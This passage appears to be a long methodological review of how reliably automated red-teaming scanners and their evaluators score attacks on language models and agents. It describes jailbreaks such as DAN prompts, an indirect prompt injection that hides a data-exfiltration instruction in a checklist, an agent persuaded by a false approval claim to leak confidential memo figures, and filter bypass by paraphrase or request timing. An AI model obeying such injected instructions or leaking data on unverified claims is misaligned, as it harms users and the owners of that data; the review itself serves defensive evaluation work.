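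Separating the effect of scoring from that of attack strength would require running every evaluator on the same responses. *When Scanners Lie* (2026), from the same laboratory, later did this on a smaller scale.

### The "margin of error"

Brokman and colleagues report a "margin of error" beside each success rate. They use the term for how often the evaluator's verdict disagreed with the human labels, not for sampling uncertainty as in opinion polls. They give no formula, but the larger figures only make sense on this reading. The highest is 26.4%, for the 2,852 "context and continuation" prompts that garak ran on Command R to try to draw out biased or offensive text. Ordinary sampling error for that many prompts would be about 1.5 percentage points.

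The study's headline figure is 37%, the largest share of successful prompts that scanners misclassified for any one attack. It counts only attacks that worked, so it is a miss rate, and the evaluator's recall for that attack was about 63%. The 26.4% maximum pools several attacks and, apparently, both kinds of error, so the two figures don't contradict each other.

The margin counts false successes and missed successes together, so readers can't use it to correct a score as the previous section described, but it does limit how far off a score can be. garak's 73% on Command R has a margin of 17.2%, so the true rate would be about 56% if every error was a false success and about 90% if every error was a miss. The same calculation gives 46% to 68% for Giskard and 38% to 64% for CyberSecEval. These ranges overlap, so evaluator error alone could have put the three scanners in the wrong order.

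PyRIT is another matter. Its margin on Command R is 0.01%, which cannot be right, for reasons that come below. But even if its evaluator had been wrong on 20% of responses, the true rate could be no higher than 28%. So errors of the size that the team measured don't explain the gap between garak and PyRIT. Most of it must come from the attacks themselves and from what each attack was trying to achieve. (All this assumes that the labelled responses were typical of the rest, which is doubtful in garak's case.)

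### How the evaluators went wrong

Of the five example mistakes the study prints, four are successful attacks the scanners missed and one is a false alarm. The team picked them as illustrations, so they don't show how common each kind is.

String matching caused an evaluator to record one successful attack as a failure. A DAN prompt told the model that it had no moral standards, and the model agreed, replying that it was "able and willing to make unethical content". The evaluator treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal because models often decline a request by calling it unethical.

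PyRIT missed another successful attack when it used a language model as the evaluator. The attack asked for two answers to each question, one ordinary and one unrestricted, and then asked how to hide one's tracks when visiting restricted websites. The target refused in the first answer and gave practical advice in the second. The evaluator correctly wrote in its explanation that the second answer supplied information, but it wrongly treated any refusal as enough to make the attack a failure. Every successful response to this prompt format includes a refusal, so an evaluator with that rule would always miss the attack.

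The false alarm came from Giskard. The attack asked the target to explain how to hack a school's computer system, and the target refused, saying that this was illegal and violated privacy. Giskard had earlier generated a requirement that the assistant offer users a way to report harmful content, even though the team had described the target to it as an assistant that works without external mechanisms. The refusal didn't offer a way to report content, so the evaluator marked it as unsafe. A better evaluator model would not have helped, because the evaluator applied the requirement correctly and the requirement itself was wrong.

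CyberSecEval missed a response in which the model wrote code to hide an attacker's control servers. Its output included no explanation, so the team could not tell why the scanner missed it. PyRIT and Giskard prompt their evaluators for reasons, which makes errors like the ones above possible to diagnose.

### Margins too small for their samples

Nine of the study's 40 margins are below 1%, and none of the nine can be an error rate from samples of the stated size, because the smallest possible error rate above zero is one mistake divided by the number of responses. For PyRIT's multi-turn attacks, the study lists 20 prompts and a margin of 0.1% on Command R. One mistake in 20 responses would be 5%. A rate of 0.1% would require 1,000 responses, nearly the size of the whole labelled dataset. PyRIT's margin of 0.01% for single-turn jailbreaks would require 10,000 responses, but the study lists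 310 prompts.

They can't be sampling margins either. With a success rate of 31% on 20 independent attempts, the usual 95% margin is about 20 points.

The most likely explanation is a unit error. If someone recorded these values as fractions and later added a percent sign, then 0.1% should be 10%. The margins for garak's gradient-based attacks, listed as 0.05% to 0.2%, would then be 5% to 20%, similar to those in the rest of the table. Nothing in the supplement confirms this or rules it out. If it's true, the scores that look most reliable in the study are no more reliable than the others.

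The paper also has smaller inconsistencies. Twenty conversations can only produce success rates in steps of 5 points, but the multi-turn rates include 31%, 9% and 19%, so the team must have run more conversations than the table suggests or averaged over something. The supplement lists 120 labelled responses for garak's jailbreaks, but no whole number of errors among them gives the 17.2% margin, since 20 errors would be 16.7% and 21 would be 17.5%.

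The study still has some value. Of the 31 margins that are at least possible, 25 lie between 10% and 20%, across all four scanners and all four models. It's reasonable to conclude that evaluators in 2024 often got about one clear-cut response in seven wrong, but the data aren't precise enough to rank the scanners by reliability.

### What the groups and labels leave out

garak had more than 20 pairs of attack and evaluator, and Giskard had nine. With the few from PyRIT and CyberSecEval, that makes about 35 types of attack, which Brokman and colleagues sorted into five groups: jailbreaks, multi-turn attacks, context and continuation, gradient-based attacks and code generation. They accept that this loses detail and argue that no comparison is possible otherwise.

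Some groups combine tests that have little in common. Under code generation, garak scored 74.3% on Command R and CyberSecEval scored 10.0%. Garak's prompts ask the model to write malware, while most of CyberSecEval's test whether it writes insecure code. Some, for example, show the model the ten lines before a known security flaw and check whether it reproduces the flaw. A model could easily do badly on one scanner's prompts and well on the other's. Giskard's context and continuation group covers stereotypes, leaks of confidential information and whether the output follows a required format.

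A scanner's overall score depends on how its group scores are weighted. Averaging garak's four group scores on Command R equally gives about 55%. Weighting them by number of prompts gives about 37%, because the context and continuation group has many prompts and a low success rate.

The team labelled less than 5% of the responses, since sending 5,475 prompts to four models produces almost 22,000 responses even with one response per prompt. For garak's jailbreaks, they labelled responses to only one collection of DAN prompts, although the group also includes encoded requests, automatically generated jailbreaks and a set of harmful questions. An evaluator that looks for "DAN:" may be much more or less accurate on those.

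Some of garak's labels come from attacks outside the group they are meant to represent. The gradient-based group consists of an attack that searches for a string of characters that will stop the model from refusing. The team instead labelled "Knownbad Signature", which tests whether the model will print strings that antivirus and spam filters recognise. For code generation, part of the labelled sample comes from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings meant to draw out offensive text. The margins for these groups are therefore weak evidence about the attacks in them.

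The team also left out every response whose outcome was ambiguous. That made the labels more reliable, but it removed the responses that are hardest to evaluate, so error rates in ordinary use were probably higher than those measured.

Even some of the remaining cases are debatable. One printed example involves ANTI-DAN, an exaggeratedly cautious persona that some DAN prompts include for contrast. The target replied "ANTI-DAN here!" and promised to help with the utmost caution. garak checks for "ANTI-DAN:" with a colon, so it recorded a failed attack, which the study counts as an error. It was an error if success means adopting the persona. But the response contained nothing harmful, so garak's result was correct if success is defined by harm, though only because the colon was missing.

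The labels also can't show how many weaknesses a scanner missed for lack of a suitable attack, because they only test the evaluators on responses that the scanners obtained. A scanner with three weak prompts and a perfect evaluator would have a margin of zero.

### A proposed quality standard

Brokman and colleagues want regulators to set minimum standards for scanners. Under their proposal, a scanner would not qualify as detecting a set of vulnerabilities if its evaluator fell below a certain accuracy on that set, even if the scanner had attacks for it. They also propose a shared platform where developers could upload their scanners and compare them on tests that are updated as new attacks appear.

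Setting a separate threshold for each kind of vulnerability is a good idea because it would stop developers from advertising coverage based on a long list of attacks. But accuracy is a poor measure, because an evaluator that never reports a success scores well when few attacks work. A workable standard would need separate thresholds for recall and the false positive rate, and the study's margins don't separate the two.

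### Later comparisons

Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison of current scanner versions that uses independent human labels. The closest study is Orq's *Three Red-Teaming Frameworks, One Judge Panel, 5,624 Attacks*, which compares promptfoo, DeepTeam and Evaluatorq. Orq makes Evaluatorq and acknowledges its potential bias.

Orq ran the three tools against GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Mistral Medium, each as a bare model, as an agent with minimal instructions and as an agent with strict ones. It then had a panel of three other language models rescore every attack by majority vote. The tools' own evaluators reported between 0.86 and 2.47 times as many successes as the panel. By its own evaluator DeepTeam had the highest success rate of the three, and by the panel it had the lowest. (The factor of 2.47 must be DeepTeam's, since no other tool could have moved from last place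 to first.)

The panel of language models can be wrong even when it is unanimous, as it was in 83.1% of cases. DeepTeam also doesn't export the intermediate steps of its attacks, so the panel had only the input and the output to judge and may have missed real successes that DeepTeam counted.

Rescoring removes one of the three factors that the Fujitsu results mix together. In a run across five categories of vulnerability, the panel counted 16.0% of promptfoo's attacks and 8.0% of DeepTeam's as successes. In a second run, which limited each tool to its five strongest multi-turn techniques, the same panel's figures were 13.9% for promptfoo and 15.8% for DeepTeam, reversing the order. DeepTeam's first figure was low largely because that run included weak techniques such as encoding the request in Base64. Even a flawless evaluator wouldn't have produced a stable ranking of these two tools, because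 the ranking depends on which attacks the user switches on.

All three tools used the same OpenAI model to write their attacks, and the model's content filter blocked a large share of DeepTeam's attacks before they reached the target. Orq therefore treats DeepTeam's rates as lower bounds.

Orq concludes that a tool's success rate is meaningful only when compared with that tool's own earlier results. Brokman and colleagues made one such comparison by running garak's context and continuation attacks on GPT-3.5, first without protection and then with NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's software for filtering a model's inputs and outputs. The share of attacks the model withstood rose from 76.1% to 95.4% with the strongest setting. Using the same scanner throughout keeps the prompts constant, but its error rates may still change. A filter could replace varied refusals with a stock sentence that a string-matching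 evaluator detects more or less reliably.

Some newer evaluators have been checked against human labels. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) used 600 labelled jailbreak attempts to test its own combination of three evaluators. The false positive rate was 2.3%, and the evaluators missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks. At those rates, a model that gives in to half of all attacks would be recorded as giving in to about 39%. Misses were most common in biology, at 33%, and least common in cybersecurity, at 11.4%. The researchers rechecked labels that disagreed with the evaluators, without seeing the earlier verdicts. Cases where a human and the evaluators had made the same mistake were not rechecked, so the true error rates may be somewhat higher.

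## Scoring the same responses with different evaluators

The 2024 Fujitsu comparison didn't show how much of each score came from the evaluator. To find out, researchers can run the attacks once, save the responses, and score them with two or more evaluators. Any difference in the attack success rate must then come from the evaluators.

The simplest measure is the disagreement rate, the share of responses on which two evaluators give different verdicts. Suppose that out of 100 responses, evaluator A counts 12 as successful attacks that B doesn't, and B counts 10 that A doesn't. They disagree on 22% of responses, but the attack success rates they report differ by only 2 percentage points, because most of the disagreements cancel out. The gap between two evaluators' scores can't exceed their disagreement rate.

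If every response either is or isn't a success, one of the two evaluators must be wrong each time they disagree, so their error rates add up to at least the 22% disagreement rate.

### garak's evaluators against a language model

Lidor Erez, Omer Hofman and two colleagues at Fujitsu applied this design to garak in *When Scanners Lie*. They ran version 0.13.2 with 25 attack categories against Mistral Small, Cohere's Command A and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. They scanned each model three times, with up to 100 prompts per category. They set the temperature to zero so each model would answer the same prompt in nearly the same way each time.

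The paper reports a total of 23,000 responses. That looks like the maximum (25 × 100 × 9 = 22,500) rather than an actual count, since the appendix lists at most 1,800 responses per scan, or 16,200 for all nine scans.

Garak's default evaluator for the category, usually a rule such as a string match, scored each response, and so did Grok-4.1, an xAI language model given general instructions for recognising a successful attack. The two disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six of them. Disagreement ranged from 1.3% in the Continuation category to 97% in Misleading, where the prompts are meant to make a model support false claims.

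To find out which evaluator was right, the team had another language model, GPT-5.2, label the responses in the 22 categories. This "verifier" saw the goal of the attack, the prompt and the response, but not the earlier verdicts. Labels like these, which come from an automated system and stand in for human ones, are silver labels. "Accuracy" in this study means agreement with them:

| Category | garak's default | Grok-4.1 |
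|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 2.0% | 93.7% |
| MalwareGen | 20.7% | 95.3% |
| Divergence | 37.0% | 100.0% |
| Topic | 51.2% | 59.5% |
| DAN | 65.7% | 92.3% |
| Latent Injection | 89.3% | 91.3% |
| ANSI Escape | 89.3% | 89.0% |
| AV Spam Scanning | 100.0% | 97.8% |
| TAP | 82.1% | 74.6% |
| Leak Replay | 88.0% | 79.0% |
| Mean of all 22 | 72.4% | 89.3% |

The default evaluator's 2% accuracy on Misleading is much worse than guessing. Reversing every verdict would make it 98% accurate, so it and the verifier must have applied nearly opposite tests. The team doesn't explain why. The default evaluator may pass a response only when it recognises a rebuttal, and it may have failed to recognise the rebuttals these models wrote.

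Another of garak's detectors counts an attack as successful if the response contains none of the refusal phrases on a fixed list taken from old ChatGPT messages. Such a rule can go out of date, because a newer model that refuses in different words would fail the test.

The default evaluator did better in four categories, but two of those leads are tiny. The percentages for most categories come in steps of a third of a point, which is consistent with 300 responses per category (100 prompts on three models). If so, the default scored 268 ANSI Escape responses correctly and Grok-4.1 scored 267. For AV Spam Scanning, the figures would be 45 and 44 out of 45. The default has a large lead only in Leak Replay, which tests whether a model completes text it has memorised, at about 264 to 237.

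### The cost of replacing evaluators

A garak scan cost the team between $14 and $15 with the default evaluators. Using Grok-4.1 for every flagged category added $5.25, about a third, but most of the benefit came much more cheaply:

| Categories switched to Grok-4.1 | Added cost per scan | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 72% |
| The few with the largest gains | $0.15 | 81.9% |
| Those and the next group | $1.66 | 88.6% |
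| All 22 | $5.25 | 89.3% |

Accuracy peaked at 89.9% with 17 categories switched and then fell, because the last switches replaced defaults that worked better. Switching Latent Injection was the most expensive change because its long prompts used almost half of the input tokens, and it raised accuracy in that category by only 2 points.

The team used the same responses to choose which evaluators to replace and to measure the improvement, so a new scan would probably gain slightly less. Accuracy also varied by language model, with GPT-4o averaging 85.3% and Microsoft's Phi-4 82.0%. A majority vote of the three models reached 88.1%, below Grok-4.1 alone. GPT-4o was right on only 60.7% of Leak Replay responses, well below garak's default.

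### How far the 72% and 89% can be trusted

The two averages leave out the three categories in which the evaluators nearly always agreed, which makes garak's defaults look slightly worse. Even if the defaults had been right on every response in those categories, their mean would be about 76%.

Each category also counts equally, whatever its size, so a few extreme ones strongly affect the average. Without Misleading and MalwareGen, the default evaluators average about 78% and Grok-4.1 about 89%. The gap shrinks from 17 points to 10. Someone who never runs those two categories can expect the smaller improvement.

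The verifier is a more serious concern because it is a language model. To check it, the first author labelled 200 responses, and his labels matched the verifier's on 186 (93%). Of the other 14, the verifier marked ten as successes that he had marked as failures, and four as failures that he had marked as successes. He helped design the system, so his labels are not an independent check, and nobody measured how often a second person would have agreed with him.

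Still, a verifier that is wrong 7% of the time can't shift an evaluator's accuracy by more than 7 points. That puts garak's defaults between 65% and 79% and Grok-4.1 between 82% and 96%, so Grok-4.1 did better on average, provided the 200 checks are typical.

The same isn't true of individual categories. Four of the 14 verifier errors were in Encoding, where the attacks disguise a request as encoded text. He checked 200 responses across 25 categories, an average of eight each, so the verifier may have been wrong on about half of those in Encoding. The two evaluators' scores there, 71.7% and 73.7%, are therefore weak evidence of which is better.

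Measured accuracy also depends on how the verifier defines success. Its instructions count a response as a success if it "satisfies, advances, or meaningfully complies with the probe goal", which includes partial compliance. A rule that requires the complete forbidden output would therefore score as less accurate even if it worked exactly as its developers intended. Grok-4.1 had similarly general instructions, so it may make some of the same mistakes as the verifier, and those would count as correct answers.

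Accuracy also counts false successes and missed successes together. The study therefore doesn't show whether garak's defaults make models look weaker or stronger than they are, and its figures can't be used in the correction formula.

The team also draws an "uncertainty" interval around each attack success rate, equal to Grok-4.1's rate plus or minus the share of responses on which Grok-4.1 and the verifier disagreed. This interval always contains the verifier's rate, but it doesn't measure sampling error, so running more prompts wouldn't narrow it. It is also symmetric even if all the errors go in one direction. According to the abstract, scores can vary by up to ±33%, but the team's formula gives an interval of about ±40 points for Topic.

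The intervals have the same width for all three models, and the team concludes that evaluator error depends mainly on the attack, not on the target. But their formula uses one agreement rate per attack, which may be why the widths are equal. The study doesn't establish whether garak's evaluators make the same mistakes on every model, which matters to anyone who ranks models.

### Tool names and tool arguments

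When the target is an agent, an evaluator has to judge what the agent did as well as what it wrote. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) audited a benchmark for indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads during an ordinary task. For example, a user asks an agent to confirm that each vendor on a checklist is in the database. A hidden comment in the checklist tells the agent to look up the vendors' bank details and email them to an outside address.

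The benchmark counted an attack as successful if the agent used any tool on the attacker's list. That list often included tools the user's task required. An agent that ignored the hidden comment would still query the database to find the vendors, and the benchmark would record a successful attack.

Shaw rescored saved logs from 258 attack runs, replacing a rule that checked only the tool name with one that also checks the arguments, such as the address on an email. The attack success rate fell from 21.7% (56 runs) to 1.2% (3 runs). This means 53 of the tool-name rule's 56 flags were wrong, a precision of about 5%.

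The 258 runs match 43 different attacks, each tried under six combinations of model and defence. The three successes appear to be one attack that worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra under three of its four settings, so Shaw's headline figure of eighteen-fold inflation is based on very few real successes. The 53 false flags are much stronger evidence against the tool-name rule.

The argument rule counts only the calls that someone listed in advance as successful attacks, so an agent that leaked the data by another route would pass. No person labelled the runs independently, so 1.2% could be slightly too low.

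### Attacks that never arrive

The benchmark also failed to deliver most of its attacks. Its program inserted the malicious text only if a field describing the location matched one of four exact phrases, and it gave no warning when the field didn't match. As a result, 39 of the 43 attack texts (91%) never reached the agent, but the benchmark still counted each one as an attempt.

Undelivered attacks normally make a target look safe. An agent can't follow an instruction that it never sees, so the evaluator records a failed attack, exactly as it would if the agent had read the instruction and ignored it. With an evaluator that makes no mistakes:

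reported rate = share of attacks delivered × success rate of delivered attacks

If only 4 of 43 attacks reach the agent, an agent that obeys every malicious instruction it receives scores 9.3%, and one that obeys half scores 4.7%. Repeating the scan doesn't help, since the same attacks fail to arrive each time. Confirming delivery and dividing by the number of attacks that arrived corrects the score.

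The effect was less predictable in the benchmark Shaw audited, because the shared test environment already contained one crude attack, and agents whose intended attack was missing faced that one instead. Shaw therefore reports the number of lost attacks but doesn't estimate how much losing them changed the success rate.

The faults together had a large effect on the results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. The original benchmark reported a 62.8% attack success rate, while Shaw's corrected version recorded no successes in 43 attacks. The agent opened the material containing the attack in 41 of those runs, so the zero isn't another delivery failure. However, Shaw's version changed the attacks and the test environment as well as the scoring, so some successes may have been real responses to the original benchmark's cruder attack. Shaw also warns against treating the zero as proof of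 safety. With no successes in 43 attempts, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true rate extends to about 8%.

A target can also look safe because it can't use tools. Another small model, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, failed all ten of Shaw's trivial tool-use tasks because it wrote ordinary text instead of calling a tool. Nearly every attack in this benchmark would fail against it for the same reason. Shaw sensibly classes its security as unmeasurable.

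garak handles part of this problem. As garak's *Reporting* explains, the scanner counts outputs that it can't score separately and leaves them out of the totals, so a group of tests with no usable responses shows 0 out of 0 instead of a perfect record. This wouldn't have caught the missing attacks in Shaw's audit, because the agents there gave normal, scoreable answers.

### Evaluators checked against human labels

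MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, checked the evaluator in its jailbreak benchmark against human labels. The evaluator judged 16.4% of hazardous responses safe and flagged 37.9% of safe responses as hazardous.

According to *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, these rates come from 859 responses, which 12 models gave to 15 harmful requests under 10 attacks. Nine people labelled the first 40 responses and mostly agreed on the final verdict, with a reliability of 0.88, and one person labelled the rest. MLCommons also used this set to choose between candidate evaluators, and an evaluator chosen this way tends to do somewhat worse on new data.

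The published error rates can't be right for the full benchmark run. An evaluator that flags 37.9% of safe responses and an even larger share of hazardous ones would flag at least 37.9% of all responses. But MLCommons reported that 18.65% of responses under attack were unsafe, and even the most effective category of attack reached only 35.7%. The evaluator must have flagged a far smaller share of safe responses in the full run than in the labelled sample, perhaps because the run contained more plain refusals. The published error rates therefore can't be used to correct the published scores, since the correction formula would give a negative true rate.

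MLCommons says the absolute rates aren't precise and relies on relative grades, assuming that much of the evaluator's error affects all models alike. It concedes that some of the error may not. Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than to plain requests. The results don't show whether these models resisted the attacks, failed to understand the disguised requests, or gave disguised answers that the evaluator failed to decode and passed as safe.

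*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six evaluators from the research literature on two sets of human-labelled responses. JADES had the highest accuracy on both sets (92.3% and 95.2%) and the lowest false positive rates (5.8% and 3.9%). StrongREJECT came second on both sets.

The second set is the harder one. It has 330 responses from GPT-4o mini with all refusals removed, and its human labels mark 73 of them as successful attacks. For three of the evaluators, the published percentages are enough to work out the number of errors:

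| Evaluator | Accuracy | Successes found (of 73) | False flags (of 257) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JADES | 95.2% | 67 | 10 | 87% |
| StrongREJECT | 93.0% | 65 | 15 | 81% |
| JailbreakBench | 85.5% | 55 | 30 | 65% |

An evaluator that never flagged anything would be right on 78% of this set, not far below JailbreakBench's 85.5%. More than a third of JailbreakBench's flags are wrong. This has less effect on its overall attack success rate, because the 18 successes it missed offset many of the 30 false flags. It would report a rate of 25.8%, against 22.1% from the human labels. That error might be acceptable to someone who only wanted the overall rate, but anyone who had to fix each flagged response would waste a lot of time.

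The developers of JADES built the first dataset, but the developers of a competing evaluator, JailMeter, built the second, so bias in the data is a less likely explanation for JADES's lead there. Mu also gave five of the six evaluators the same underlying language model, which makes the comparison of methods fairer, but the results may differ from those of the versions people normally use.

The sixth evaluator, the HarmBench classifier, used its own model and reached 88.3% accuracy on the first set. However, it missed most of the successful Llama-3 attacks in the study by Wan and colleagues. An evaluator can do well on one set of responses and badly on another, so even a careful test like Mu's can't establish the error rate of someone else's scan.

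### The figures garak publishes

Users have to look up each detector's measured results in garak's file of detector scores, because the file's documentation doesn't list them. The documentation's only entry is an example of the format, and its accuracy of 0.85 doesn't follow from the other numbers in the entry.

The developers caution that F1 may not mean much for string-matching detectors because they always behave the same way. They say a low score may show room for improvement rather than a fault. That is reasonable as a description of the code, but for someone reading the scan results, a successful attack that the detector misses is still an error, even if the detector misses it consistently.

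When garak has error rates for a detector, it uses them to calculate the confidence interval around the attack success rate. Otherwise, according to the documentation, "a perfect detector is assumed". Some intervals in a report can therefore account for detector error while others reflect only sampling error. Suppose an untested detector wrongly flags 20% of responses from a model that refuses everything. After 1,000 responses, the interval would run from about 17.5% to 22.5%, and after 10,000 from about 19% to 21%, although the true rate is zero.

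## Applications with planted weaknesses, and the lack of commercial comparisons

Rescoring saved responses shows how well an evaluator judges the attacks a scanner sent. It can't show which weaknesses the scanner missed because it had no suitable attack. Testers can count those misses only if they already know the application's weaknesses, and the simplest way to know them is to plant them in the application.

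### A weak chatbot and its repaired twin

NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* (2026) describes a chatbot that the security consultancy made vulnerable on purpose. The chatbot has three tools, which look up the weather, fetch company documents and send email. Ordinary users are allowed to use only the weather tool, but no code enforces this. The application adds a note about the user's role before each message and relies on the model to refuse requests for the other tools, so a user who persuades the model to comply can get the documents.

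A repaired twin would check the user's role in the code before running a tool, whatever the model decided. The tester runs the scanner on both versions and matches each flag to the planted weakness:

- If the scanner flags unauthorised tool use in the weak version, that is a true positive. If it doesn't, that is a false negative.
- If it flags the same thing in the repaired version, that is a false positive.
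- If it flags something else in either version, a person has to check, because an application can have weaknesses that nobody planted.

With many such pairs, the weak versions give the scanner's recall and the repaired versions give its false positive rate.

NVISO ran promptfoo's access-control tests on the weak chatbot. Promptfoo reported that 93.33% of the tests passed, but a manual check found a successful attack that the evaluator had missed, lowering the figure to 86.66%. These percentages fit a run of 15 tests in which two attacks worked and the evaluator recognised one. So promptfoo missed half of the successful attacks, and it would have missed the planted weakness entirely if the evaluator had misjudged the other one.

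NVISO didn't test a repaired version, so the false positive rate is unknown. The evaluator raised its one correct flag because the chatbot claimed to be showing the contents of a confidential file. A model with no access to the file could invent contents and make the same claim, and an evaluator that read only the reply would flag a leak that never happened.

### Four targets with fixed responses

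Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, used several versions of one target. The scanner is a proprietary program with 25 components, mostly for ordinary web attacks, and Maiorano added four of them to test language-model applications. The targets are small programs that imitate a chatbot:

- The first has no defences.
- The second has a refusal filter, which blocks requests that match any of eight patterns.
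- The third has budget controls: a cap on response length, a single permitted model and a limit of five requests per second.
- The fourth has all of these, requires a login to see the list of tools, and removes credentials and personal data from text.

Before the first run, Maiorano fixed a set of 17 attacks and recorded which targets each one should work on. The attacks cover five of the ten classes in a well-known list of risks for language-model applications from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. Maiorano then scanned each target ten times. Every run produced the same number of flags:

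| Weakness class | No defences | Refusal filter | Budget controls | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 12 | 0 | 0 (missed) | 0 |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | 9 | 9 | 0 (missed) | 0 |
| Excessive agency (tool list open to anyone) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| System prompt leakage | 3 | 0 | 0 (missed) | 0 |
| Unbounded consumption (no limit on costs) | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 25 | 6 | 0 |

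Maiorano scored each of the 20 combinations of class and target. The scanner flagged nine of the 12 it should have flagged, a recall of 75%. It flagged none of the other eight, so its precision was 100%.

The recall figure comes from an easy test. Maiorano designed both the attacks and the targets' responses to them. For example, the undefended target reveals its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) when a request contains the word "verbatim", and one of the attacks uses that word. The test also counts a whole class as found after a single flag, so a scanner that recognised only one of six jailbreaks would get full credit for jailbreaks.

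All three misses happened on the target with budget controls. The scanner sent requests so quickly that it hit the rate limit, and the target rejected later attacks that it would otherwise have accepted. Maiorano argues that these aren't scanner errors, because the attacks did fail. But it's fair to count them as misses, because the target had no defence against jailbreaks and an attacker who sent requests more slowly could have got through. In Maiorano's own follow-up, this target blocked at least 98% of attacks when requests arrived in quick succession, but none when there was a pause of 300 milliseconds between them.

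The precision figure excludes the scanner's 21 older components. On the fully defended target, those components raised 37 flags, all of which a user would have had to check. Most of the flags were false, because one component counted the refusal message as evidence that its attack had worked.

### Paraphrased attacks

The scanner found no jailbreaks on the target with the refusal filter, and Maiorano counts this as correct. A second experiment casts doubt on that. Maiorano took a larger set of 60 attacks, had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash write five paraphrases of each, and sent them all to the targets. The refusal filter blocked:

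- 4 of 20 jailbreaks in their original wording, and 5 of 100 paraphrases
- 2 of 8 attempts to extract the system prompt, and none of 40 paraphrases

These block rates measure the filter, not the scanner's recall, because Maiorano sent these requests without using the scanner. But 16 of the 20 original jailbreaks got past the filter even before anyone reworded them. The filter had protected the target only against the six jailbreaks the scanner knew. In a real application, some of the others would probably have worked, and the scanner's clean result would have been a false negative.

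A repaired twin can therefore make a scanner look better than it is if developers test their repair only against the scanner's own attacks. The scanner then has no other attacks to try, but it still gets credit for reporting nothing.

### What fixed responses leave out

Ten identical runs add little evidence beyond the first, because a target with fixed responses would produce the same table after a thousand. The scanner's only random choice is which model name to request, and the targets treat every name alike.

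If the target uses a real model, an attack that works only some of the time may fail on every attempt in a scan. Measuring recall on such a target therefore takes repeated scans, and the result depends on how many attempts each scan makes.

Real models also vary their wording, which makes refusals harder to recognise. Maiorano put Gemini 2.5 Flash behind the full set of defences and got the same block rates as with the refusal filter alone. He concludes that Gemini's own safety training added no measurable protection against these attacks. However, he counted an attack as blocked only if the target returned an error code or the stock phrase "cannot help with that", so Gemini could have refused many attacks in other words without those refusals being counted.

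Orq tested a vulnerable agent and a hardened one, both using real models. The success rate on the hardened agent was lower for all three tools:

| Tool | Vulnerable agent | Hardened agent |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluatorq | 47.3% | 14.9% |
| promptfoo | 28.7% | 8.4% |
| DeepTeam | 22.0% | 4.6% |

Orq changed only the hardened agent's system prompt, so that agent isn't a fully repaired version of the original. Attacks that still succeeded against it may be real successes, so they can't be counted as false positives. On GPT-5 Mini, the hardened prompt made system prompt leakage more common. Neither agent had working tools, so an attack on a tool could at most produce text that looked like a tool call.

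### Tests on real applications

*GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses ten agent applications written by other developers, including ones for email, banking and home automation. It defines 46 scenarios, each with a security rule for the attacker to break. A separate program checks the application's records to see whether the attack broke the rule, so the result doesn't depend on the scanner's verdict or the agent's claims. The benchmark supports promptfoo, PyRIT, DeepTeam and Dreadnode, but the published results cover only two runs, both with promptfoo.

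In one run, promptfoo posed as a colleague in an office group chat and tried to get figures from a confidential memo. The chat's agent refused at first. In its fourth message, promptfoo claimed that the project lead had approved the request, and the agent accepted this without checking. After the fifth message, the agent got the figures from a private agent that held the memo, then posted them in the chat. The run was limited to five messages, and promptfoo would have found nothing if the limit had been four.

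In the other run, promptfoo sent ten messages to a coding agent and failed to get a secret key. Nobody has shown that any attack can get the key out of that agent, so this result doesn't count as a missed finding.

Using weaknesses already found in real software avoids this problem. *AgentXploit* (2026) collects 72 of them from 12 agent projects, each with the vulnerable version and a program that checks whether an attack worked. Where developers have since fixed the weakness, the patched version could serve as the repaired twin. However, the collection is for auditors who can read the source code, which a scanner of live applications usually can't.

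### Misses and untested classes

Maiorano's scanner missed three classes of weakness on one target. It was never tested on five others from the OWASP list: supply-chain weaknesses, poisoned data or models, unsafe handling of outputs, weaknesses in stored embeddings (the numerical form in which many applications search documents), and misinformation. The imitation chatbots lack the parts where most of these could occur. The 75% recall excludes these five classes, but someone who relied on the scanner would still be unprotected against them. OWASP's *AI security testing* advises testers to list untested classes explicitly and treat the gaps as findings.

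Sellers sometimes claim, without test results, that scanners miss a class of weakness. Giskard (2026) claims that scanners which send only single prompts cannot detect tool misuse or attacks that change an agent's goal. NVISO's test contradicts the claim about tool misuse, because promptfoo flagged a single message that persuaded the chatbot to use the document tool without permission. Multi-turn attacks may well find more.

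### What is public about commercial scanners

No independent test of several commercial scanners on live AI applications appears to be public. Maiorano names six companies whose attack-simulation products include modules for language models, and says none publishes comparable results by weakness class. CSET reviewed 23 tools, but its four main observations concern the tools' structure, use of generative AI, interfaces and level of detail in their output, not their accuracy.

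Buyers of scanners for ordinary source code have more published comparisons to consult. *RealVuln* (2026) compares 15 scanners on the same deliberately vulnerable applications. It also cites an earlier test of 36 commercial and open-source scanners, in which the best fully automated tool found only 22.7% of the known vulnerabilities.

One obstacle for AI products is access. In 2024, Palit and Woods (2025), in *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions*, identified 13 security tools for language models, nine of them closed-source. They tested only seven because most owners of the closed products didn't take part. Just four of the nine offered free trials. The results cover all four open-source tools but only three closed ones: Lakera Guard, Azure Prompt Shield and Calypso AI Moderator. (The paper's section on limitations gives the number of closed tools as four.)

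These tools are protective filters that decide whether an incoming prompt is malicious, whereas scanners send attacks and judge the responses, so the filters' error rates don't apply to scanners. The study does show how misleading a single figure can be. Of its 500 test prompts, 75.8% were malicious. ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo, the baseline, was 84.8% accurate but flagged 43.8% of the harmless prompts. When Palit and Woods added each application's instructions to the prompts, it flagged 85.9% of the harmless ones but was still 78.4% accurate. Lakera Guard, tested without those instructions, flagged only 5.7% of the harmless prompts but missed half of the malicious ones.

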